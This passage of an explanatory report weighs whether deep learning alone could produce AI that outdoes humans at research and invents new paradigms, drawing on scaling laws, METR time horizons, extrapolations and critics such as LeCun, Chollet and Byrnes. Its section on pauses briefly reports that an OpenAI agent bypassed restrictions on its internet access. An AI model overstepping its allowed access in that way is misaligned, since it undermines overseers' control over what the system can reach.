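# Could deep learning alone produce AI that surpasses humans at research and invents new learning paradigms?

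## What the question asks

Deep learning is the technique behind chatbots, image generators and most of what people now call AI. It trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, and since 2012 it has displaced most rival approaches. Some forecasters think that if it keeps improving as it has, it will produce AI that is better than humans at research, including research into new ways for machines to learn. An AI might then find the successor to today's methods before humans do. Others think that deep learning, or at least the large language model, lacks something such research needs, and that people will have to supply it.

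People on both sides use "deep learning", "paradigm" and "research" to mean different things, so some of their disagreement is about what the words mean. It helps to define these terms first.

### Deep learning, in outline

In deep learning, as Cotra explains in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, engineers search for a program that does a task well instead of writing out the steps, as they would in ordinary programming. They usually know little about the inner workings of the program they find. That program is a neural network, which is made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

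Training sets the weights. The training software runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and computes an error L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope of the error: how much L would rise if w rose slightly. The software moves each weight a small step the other way:

w (new) = w (old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a large network repeats it an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning is a variant that adjusts the weights to raise a reward instead of lowering an error. Jeff Dean of Google points out in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that nearly all of this work consists of a few linear algebra operations, mostly matrix multiplication, so chips built for those operations speed up the whole field. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean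 hoped that using 64 processors instead of one would let networks solve interesting problems, but he writes that they needed about a million times more computing power.

A network's architecture is the fixed plan of what its parts compute and how they connect. Its learning algorithm is the rule for changing its weights. Engineers can change either one without changing the other. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that some critics of today's systems blame the structure of the models, while others blame the way companies train them.

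A large language model, or LLM, is a deep network that first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. In further training, people (and increasingly other AI systems) rate its answers, and the ratings serve as rewards. It also practises on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as writing programs that must pass a test or proofs that a checker can confirm. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, however much the model is used.

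Four dates give the outline of how the field got here:

- 2012: AlexNet, a deep network that recognises objects in photographs, wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. One or two entries used deep learning that year, and by the next year almost all did, according to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*
- 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer, an architecture in which each position in a text can draw directly on the others.
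- 2022: ChatGPT brings LLMs trained on human feedback to the general public.
- 2024: Reasoning models arrive. These are LLMs that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and so spend more computation on a hard question.

The dates are approximate. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, dates modern deep learning to 2010 and neural networks to the 1950s. A list of inventions also leaves out other ingredients, such as data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* gives much of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough to the ImageNet collection of photographs, and suggests that without AlexNet some other architecture might have made use of it. The list has no successor to the transformer, which almost every leading model still used as of July 2026, as TheSequence noted in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026).

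### How big is a "new paradigm"?

The term "paradigm" comes from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it in at least two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that other scientists copy the method, such as Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field. In the broad sense, it is everything a research community holds fixed while it works, including theories, instruments, values and standards for a good answer. Holding these fixed lets scientists do "normal science", which is solving puzzles they have good reason to think solvable. They ignore or explain away results that do not fit, until so many accumulate that they lose confidence in the paradigm. A revolution follows,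 in which the community revises what it had held fixed. Kuhn added that rival paradigms have no common measure for ranking them.

AI researchers use the word much more loosely than Kuhn did, and will call something a new paradigm even if no crisis preceded it. The ImageNet contest also tested old and new methods on the same photographs and scored them the same way, whereas Kuhn thought rival paradigms lacked a common measure. The part of his idea worth keeping is that a paradigm sets what researchers vary and what they leave alone. Paradigms in this sense can be broad or narrow.

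| Size of the change | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweak within the transformer | One component | The overall plan and the training | Mixture of experts |
| New architecture | The plan of the network | Many layers, gradient descent | The transformer itself in 2017 |
| New training method | Where the error or reward comes from | Often the architecture | Verifiable rewards |
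| Replacement for gradient-trained networks | The network, gradient descent, or both | Perhaps only the computers | None so far |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Mixture of experts divides parts of a network into many sub-networks and trains a router to pick a few for each input; Dean gives the example of two or three out of 2,048. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, under 6%, for each word fragment. Mixture of experts is a tweak, yet Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, calls it arguably the biggest practical advance since the transformer. Verifiable rewards didn't change the architecture, but *Transformer* credits them with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

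Some cases fall between two rows. Jamba, for instance, mixes the transformer's attention layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it. One could call this a large tweak or a small new architecture, and the choice matters little.

The bottom row, the largest size of change, has no modern example, but the move from symbolic AI to trained networks is a precedent. Symbolic AI builds in human knowledge as explicit rules. In the 1970s, for example, researchers interviewed doctors and wrote hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing bacterial infections. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a "brain-like" kind of AI very different from LLMs, which would be a far bigger change than a tweak.

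Astral Codex Ten asks how far back one would have to go to find the common ancestor of today's LLMs and a future AI with fully general abilities. The blog guesses that the two will share neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Whether or not that guess is right, the question is worth asking anyone who says that AI "needs a new paradigm", because they could mean anything from a better attention layer to a replacement for deep learning.

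### What "alone" leaves out

"Deep learning alone" has at least three readings:

1. Today's LLMs made larger, with more weights, data and computation and otherwise the same recipe.
2. Any deep network trained by any deep-learning method, including architectures and training methods that nobody has invented yet.
3. Deep networks together with the search procedures, software tools and proof checkers that engineers build around them.

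AlphaZero shows how much the meaning of "deep learning alone" matters. DeepMind built this system in 2017, and it learned to play chess better than Stockfish, a leading conventional program, without using human games. If the phrase means larger LLMs, AlphaZero does not qualify, because it contains no language model. It also does not qualify if the phrase means a deep network by itself. The network proposes and evaluates moves, but a hand-written search procedure looks ahead through the possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays worse without it. AlphaZero does qualify if the search counts as part of the deep learning system.

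The critics' answers also depend on the reading. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects LLMs as the route to general AI but thinks the first such systems may still belong to deep learning, so he answers no to the first reading and perhaps yes to the second. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, so his answer to the second is no, and his answer to the third depends on what that something else is. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model needs to be joined to a symbolic procedure. But a proof checker is a symbolic procedure, and LLM developers already use proof checkers in training.

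The third reading therefore needs a limit, or it would include every machine that contains a neural network. A reasonable limit is to allow only tools of the general kind now in use, such as search, code execution, file storage and automatic checkers. If people first had to invent a new kind of symbolic reasoning engine and add it to the system, deep learning alone would not have been enough.

The first reading is too narrow for this forecast. Progress since 2012 came partly from the transformer, human feedback and verifiable rewards, so anyone who extrapolates that rate of progress is already assuming further inventions of about the same size.

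### Research dominance

The forecast is about research dominance, in which AI systems do every part of research, including choosing the questions, better than the best human teams, so that human help adds little.

Helping researchers falls well short of surpassing humans at research. A tool that doubles a scientist's output still leaves the scientist to decide what to work on. Doing set tasks well also differs from surpassing humans at research, though the two are easier to confuse. In a set task, someone has already chosen the question and usually provided a way to tell success from failure. Nobody had set the transformer's inventors the task of replacing recurrent networks with attention, and they had no known answer to check against.

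Forecasters make this distinction in their milestones. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can carry out experiments far faster than a company's best engineer, and explicitly excludes coming up with ideas and setting priorities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has an "automated coder", which replaces a project's entire coding staff, and a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research and makes human researchers obsolete. The two differ in research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, the superhuman AI researcher has to match the taste of the project's top human researcher. Research dominance is a slightly higher bar because it means beating the best teams, but the superhuman AI researcher is the closest published milestone.

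Some remarkable achievements would not meet the standard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from end to end, at least as a proof of concept with a non-frontier model. It could do so by following a known method without a mistake, without inventing a better one.

### Two claims that come apart

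The sufficiency claim is that deep learning, improving at its past rate, will reach research dominance without first being replaced by another paradigm. "Paradigm" here means the largest size of change in the table, so a new architecture trained by gradient descent would still be deep learning. The order claim is that AI, not humans, will find the next major architecture or paradigm, if either does. For this claim, a successor to the transformer would count.

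Neither claim implies the other, but they fit together well, and people often hold both. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, thinks it plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate all or almost all of AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts to start soon after research speeds up.

Suppose a human team publishes an architecture in 2028 that beats the transformer as clearly as the transformer beat its predecessors. Laboratories adopt it, progress continues at the same rate as before, and AI reaches research dominance in 2033. The sufficiency claim is then true, because deep learning produced that AI, but the order claim is false because people found the next architecture first.

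Now suppose that LLMs stop improving when they are superb at running experiments but still poor at choosing them. Engineers set a few thousand of them to work on alternatives to gradient descent, one of them finds a method that works, and the new method goes on to outdo human researchers. The order claim is then true, because AI made the discovery, but deep learning itself did not surpass human researchers. Transformer mentions people who similarly speculate that a paradigm shift may be necessary but that humans need not be the ones to make it. The discoverer would not need to be an LLM. Automated architecture search, which Dean describes, tests many network structures and keeps what works. Such a search could find a better architecture while being useless at every other part of research.

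The claims affect each other's odds. The sooner research dominance arrives, the less time human researchers have to find a successor to deep learning first. Someone who expects dominance by 2030 has much more reason to believe the order claim than someone who expects it in 2060, even if both are sure that deep learning will be enough.

People also make a third claim, that humans will never find the next architecture, which is easy to confuse with the order claim. It could turn out to be true for any of three reasons. AI might find the next architecture first. Nothing much better might exist, because the transformer and its relatives may already be close to the best that anyone can do with the available hardware. Or a better design might exist that neither finds, because AI systems stop improving before they are good enough to find it and people either miss it or don't look. If no human has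 produced a successor to the transformer by 2040, that alone won't show which explanation is right. In the last two cases, the order claim would be true only on a technicality, because it includes the words "if anyone does".

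## The case that deep learning is enough: extending the trend since 2012

In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early public version of the argument that progress since 2012 points towards AI as capable as people. He told a conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of results and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reported that his evidence was a list of barriers deep learning had broken through. For example, the error rate on ImageNet photographs had dropped from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. Sutskever did not guarantee that the trend would continue, and the account of his talk doesn't mention AI inventing new ways to learn, a possibility that today's version of the argument depends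 on heavily.

### The argument in five premises

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, contains a long defence of the view. Abram Demski thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost everything better than people, could well arrive by 2030. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has good grounds for that much confidence. Demski admits that his view is unsettled. His median estimate is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

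Put together, the arguments of Demski and others on his side come to this:

1. Since 2012, deep learning systems have improved at a fairly steady rate on broad measures of ability.
2. Whatever produced that improvement will continue for some years at about the same rate. This includes larger training runs, and also new inventions about as big as the transformer or human feedback.
3. At that rate, AI systems soon become very good at the skills that take up most of the work in AI research, such as programming and running experiments.
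4. AI systems with those skills speed up AI research enough to remove their remaining weaknesses, including any weakness at choosing questions.
5. All of this happens before developers run out of money, power or data, or decide to stop.

It follows that deep learning reaches research dominance before another paradigm replaces it.

The conclusion is only that scaled-up machine learning could produce an AI that outdoes people at research. Someone can accept this and still expect AI systems in the distant future to use nothing like gradient descent, since such an AI might soon design something better.

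The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts LLMs in the same machine-learning paradigm as MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, and thinks there could be a continuous path from one to the other. He was replying to a writer who considers the two wildly different. Under Greenblatt's definition, a successor that differed from LLMs as much as MuZero does would still support the claim that deep learning is enough. That makes the claim more likely to be true, but less useful to anyone who wants to know whether today's methods are enough.

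### Why only some skills have to improve

Demski began with a simple extrapolation. GPT-1 wrote at about the level of an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 at that of a high-school student in 2020, and GPT-4 at that of an undergraduate in 2023. If this trend continued, AI would soon pass the best experts in every field. Benson-Tilsen objected that these models learned from human writing, so progress might well stall around the human level. Demski agreed that the objection defeats this version of the argument.

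His replacement, for which he credits AI 2027, assumes much less. LLMs need to improve only at the skills that speed up AI research, and other abilities can catch up later. Suppose that a model in 2028 writes and debugs training code better than any engineer, but has a poor grasp of physical objects and needs thousands of examples to learn what a child learns from three. Those weaknesses would matter little if a few hundred thousand copies of the model were helping to fix them.

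Someone at a live version of the debate compared it to whack-a-mole. Critics name a weakness, Demski thinks of a way round it, and the critics name another, so he ought to expect weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet. Demski answers that AI developers can fail as often as they like, because a failed training run costs money but they can try again. He thinks AI safety is different, because the first missed problem could be fatal. Humans also don't have to fix every weakness themselves if AI can at some point take over the work.

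This is the strongest part of the case, provided that people can name and test the weaknesses quickly. Poor research taste may be the most important weakness, and it is slow to test. Researchers may have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was any good, which slows the cycle of failing and trying again.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that automating the laborious parts of research would speed it up, but doubts that it would more than double the pace of the work that counts. The ideas he thinks are missing are of a kind that most researchers never have, and ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many. If such thinking takes up half of a project, removing all the other work can at most double its speed. Demski replies that fields differ. In his experience, almost anyone who sits down with a typical algorithm can make it faster, and a few such improvements together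 may make it 10 or 100 times faster. He expects AI research to be similar, because researchers can test an idea by running it.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives some support to each of them. Researchers solve a domain when they concentrate on it, and skill only sometimes spreads to other domains by itself. That fits Demski's view that directed effort fixes weaknesses one at a time. But as scaling gets more expensive, each further task also costs more to solve, so the number of retries is limited.

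### On what scale is progress steady?

Researchers who train models of different sizes find that error falls with computation along a smooth curve, which they describe with a scaling law:

L = L0 + a × C^(−b)

L is the model's error at predicting text, and C is the computation used to train it. L0 is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict every next word. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to measurements. Only the part of the error above L0 can shrink, and b determines how fast. With b = 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies that part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%.

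| Computation | Reducible error that remains (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the reducible error by the same proportion, so the error plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. People often mean this when they call progress steady. On ordinary axes, the same curve flattens almost at once. Halving the reducible error takes a million times the computation.

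For some years, developers increased training computation exponentially. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI took this trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

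In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. He pointed out that if computation had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He cited Carey (2018), who expected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth would reach physical and financial limits within the decade. Garfinkel added that in other sciences, people nearly always treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, spend exponentially more on research and find new drugs at about the same rate as before.

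François Chollet, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument about science as a whole in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. Researchers with equal effort to spend took turns choosing the discoveries that would give them the highest total importance. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that a field needs exponentially more resources to advance at a constant rate, and he thought the same held for paradigm shifts. As he acknowledged, the result depends on his assumption that the supply of discoveries is finite. With an unlimited supply, progress would be proportional to effort.

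Garfinkel and Chollet are right that steady progress has required exponential inputs, but the gains can still be large in practice, because a modest fall in error can greatly extend what a system can do. Suppose a model attempts a task of n steps and gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others and with no chance to correct itself. It finishes the task with probability (1 − e)^n. It therefore has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task if e is 1%, and a 138-step task if e is 0.5%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task within reach, so an error rate that falls by a constant percentage each year gives exponential growth in task length.

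Progress in chess can also be described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Under the Elo system, a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

### What the broad measures show

Two measures try to track general ability over time. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, and puts the models on one scale. The other is the time horizon of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

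P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
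| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). In the first, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. The slowdown that Garfinkel thought likely in 2019 has therefore not appeared on this measure, although computation could have run into its limits in the seven years since.

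However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it, and the index reflects only what benchmarks test. Benson-Tilsen observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always short, similar to one another and easy to mark, because other tasks would make poor benchmarks. Someone could keep improving on such tests without getting any closer to founding a new field.

METR's tasks are longer, but its measurements have reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 also predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Estimates of the time horizon's doubling time vary more. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019.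 The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated 4.2 months for the cyber time horizon at 80% success.

### A worked extrapolation

If the horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach a longer horizon H is

months = d × log2(H / H0)

This projection starts from 16 hours, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.4 doublings (a 10.4-fold increase), and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7 (a 125-fold increase).

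| Horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

If the starting value is wrong and the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, every date comes one doubling earlier, which is four months in one column and seven in the other. The choice of doubling time matters more, because it moves the date for a horizon of one working year by almost two years. Both columns also assume that a trend measured on tasks that take minutes or hours holds for tasks that take a month or a year, which nobody has been able to check.

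Even if the forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon is correct, AI may not surpass humans at research. A system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its horizon at 80% or 95% success is shorter. Long tasks also aren't necessarily hard. An engineer might take a year to convert a large program from one programming language to another without needing any new ideas. Most importantly, METR chooses and scores the tasks, whereas a researcher who spends a year on a new architecture may have to notice after two months that the plan is failing and choose a different goal. Some of these abilities probably improve along with the horizon, since a system that works for weeks without help has to notice its own mistakes. But a system could get much better at finishing projects while getting only slightly better at choosing them.

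The extrapolation therefore supports the premise that AI will soon have the skills used in most research work, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI with those skills can acquire research taste.

### The inventions inside the trend

The main weakness of the argument lies in its second premise, which needs inventions as big as the transformer to keep coming.

A company can be fairly sure of getting the chips it orders, but more computation doesn't guarantee new methods like the transformer. In an appendix to its 2018 post, OpenAI listed important results that had needed very little computation. It estimated that training the transformer in the original paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Its estimate for the production version of Google's earlier neural translation system was 79, almost 900 times as much.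 The Adam optimizer, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, took less than 0.0007.

Benson-Tilsen uses horses as an analogy. Suppose the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and someone predicts a horse-drawn carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies, so the growth in vehicle power was not evidence of what horses could do.

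The holders of the sufficiency claim have three replies, and they differ in how much they would establish.

Demski points to the companies' record of changing course when a method runs into diminishing returns. OpenAI moved from pure text prediction to human feedback in 2022 and to reasoning models in 2024. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Sutskever said that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had come from scaling. Larger runs now took more time and infrastructure, he said, but he expected improvements in many areas to keep progress going. Two successful changes in about two years are decent evidence that more changes of that size will follow, but weak evidence that larger ones will, because both kept the transformer and gradient descent.

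Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the forecast would hold even if progress required a new paradigm. He says companies have no reason to risk one while LLMs still improve with more computation. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, until one works and scaling resumes where it left off, "going at the same rate". In his view, scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, but a new method could start large because the data centres would already be built.

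Alexander gives no data for the claim about the rate, and new methods have sometimes changed the rate or the level of progress. Progress on Epoch's index sped up by about 90% in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared, and AlexNet brought a sudden jump on ImageNet. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the old rate to carry over exactly. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. A shortage of computing power explains part of that gap and is less likely to delay the next paradigm, but the estimate of a "few months of confusion" is still an optimistic guess.

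Even if Alexander is right about the rate, his argument supports the claim that deep learning is enough only if the new paradigm is still a form of deep learning. Otherwise, it supports only the predicted date.

The boldest reply is that AI will take over the inventing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how improvements in AI software could feed back into AI research. Ordinary improvements that build on one another would be enough for this, without a sudden jump in ability. Companies have begun to report movement in this direction. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

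Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, argues that this reasoning is circular. Deep learning research may well produce a model that is superb at what deep learning researchers do now, and that model may then improve its successors very quickly. But it would improve them in the ways people already do, so AI would reach the same outcome sooner, whether that is unlimited progress or a dead end.

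Ruthenis's objection counts against the assumption that automation is enough by itself, but it is weaker if AI speeds up human inventors, as Demski also expects. Engineers who no longer have to write code or watch over experiments can try more ideas, and one of them may find a way out of the dead end. Progress could then be as rapid as forecast, but it would depend on a human invention. For AI to do the inventing itself, deep learning must produce a competent inventor before it needs the invention to progress further. Whether it can is disputed, and the trend lines don't settle the question because nobody has tracked AI's ability to invent over time.

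Chollet thought that even an AI that was competent at inventing would slow down. In his model, each discovery makes the AI faster but adds less knowledge than the last, so its total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its rate of progress falls towards zero unless its computing resources grow exponentially. Like his model of science, this one assumes that the stock of discoveries is limited. He conceded that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. An AI that surpassed every human researcher during that early phase would satisfy the sufficiency claim, even if its progress later slowed.

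### Money, power, data and pauses

Demski does not expect the present rate of progress to last, because he thinks the rapid growth in computing clusters can't continue beyond 2030 without something extraordinary happening, and may slow from 2028. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2030, he would sharply lower his estimate of the chance that it arrives in each following year, both because computation would be growing more slowly and because the failure would be some evidence against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen finds this sharp drop odd. He argues that developers might need anywhere from a little to a great deal more algorithmic work, and he sees no reason for the probability to be concentrated around one more large increase in computation.

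The growth in spending shows why Demski sets a date. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and it cited a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That sum includes buildings and much else besides training, so it is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's figures. But three more years of growth at 77% would take it to about $4 trillion in 2029. By then, investors would have to see very large profits or expect them soon.

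Electricity poses a similar problem. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the largest operational site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times as big would need the output of nine or ten reactors. Developers can spread training across several sites and buy more efficient chips, so power is more likely to slow the growth of computation than to stop it.

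Data may run short sooner. *Will scaling work* sets out a sceptical estimate that further scaling needs about 100,000 times as much data as seems to exist. Reusing text and adding images and video would add to the supply once, but wouldn't make it grow exponentially. Demski sees two ways round the shortage. Models can generate their own training material by practising on tasks with verifiable rewards. They can also learn from less text, as in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest where entrants got transformers to roughly the level of GPT-2 using about as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was much worse than current models. Demski thinks small budgets explain the gap and a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4, which is possible, but the contest doesn't show it.

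Developers can also choose to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). After an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Short pauses hardly affect the extrapolation, since two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time. But if a lasting slowdown raised the doubling time to 12 months, the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in early 2033 instead of July 2028.

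None of these limits would show that deep learning lacks anything research requires. But a long pause in the largest training runs would make it more likely that human researchers find the next architecture before AI does. They would have more time, and a person with a new idea for an architecture may need far less computation than a company training its next flagship model.

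## The case that a different kind of learning is needed

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to look for something better than the LLM, and investors have given some of them a billion dollars or more. They doubt that larger LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, but they disagree about how much of today's method must be replaced. Some would keep deep learning and change what a network predicts or when it learns. Steven Byrnes expects a different learning algorithm altogether.

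### What each critic would replace

Yann LeCun would keep deep networks but change what they predict. An LLM predicts the next word, and a video generator predicts pixels, most of which don't matter for deciding what to do next. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses each observation into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. A system watching a street could then predict where the cars will go without predicting how every leaf will move. He wants to pair this with a second system that acts, observes the results and learns from them. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun left Meta in 2025, and his startup AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. In September 2026 he still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human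 intelligence*).

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, would use deep learning without training on human examples. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn everything from their own experience, as AlphaZero learned chess.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He complained that models generalise much worse than people, but declined to describe his remedy, so nobody outside his company can judge it.

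Jerry Tworek worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI and believed it was the last missing piece. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, but he came to find the method inadequate while working on it. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him, gives his reasons. Researchers design training tasks for the abilities they want and then test models on similar tasks, so scores rise. But users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody trained for, and the model can't learn from them. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the pretraining of Google's Gemini models. He considers deep learning research "done", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Yet he and Anil don't insist on discarding the transformer, and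 their remedy may turn out to be deep learning by this report's definition.

Gary Marcus and François Chollet each want to combine deep learning with another method. Marcus thinks deep networks reason unreliably about cases unlike their training examples, and he would add explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*). In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so doing well on a task after practising on millions of examples is little evidence of it. He favours program synthesis, which searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples, with a deep network guiding the search. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to test how efficiently systems acquire new skills, did not claim that Astra was AGI even after it scored 62.7% on the newest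 set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

An LLM that writes a program, runs it and revises it after an error is already a crude form of what Chollet proposes. The sufficiency claim allows tools such as code execution, so if this approach keeps improving, Chollet could be right about the remedy and the sufficiency claim could still be true.

*Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a survey in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But most of the 475 respondents were academics, and they answered before the gains of the past year and a half. The question also covered only current approaches, while the claim that deep learning is enough allows new methods. Demis Hassabis, who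 runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that there was roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. If those ideas are about as big as the transformer, deep learning is still enough.

### Byrnes's argument from the human cortex

Byrnes goes further than the other critics. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he thinks LLMs will never write a business plan, found a company and take it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, whatever training or tools developers add. People do such things without an outside intelligence assigning their next task, and Byrnes thinks another kind of AI will too.

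Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes that the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns to see, speak or do mathematics as needed. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. He argues that none can be both correct and complete, because a programmer could turn such a theory into a simulation that does what the cortex does, and existing simulations can do far less. He concludes that there is at least one learning algorithm capable of science that nobody has discovered yet.

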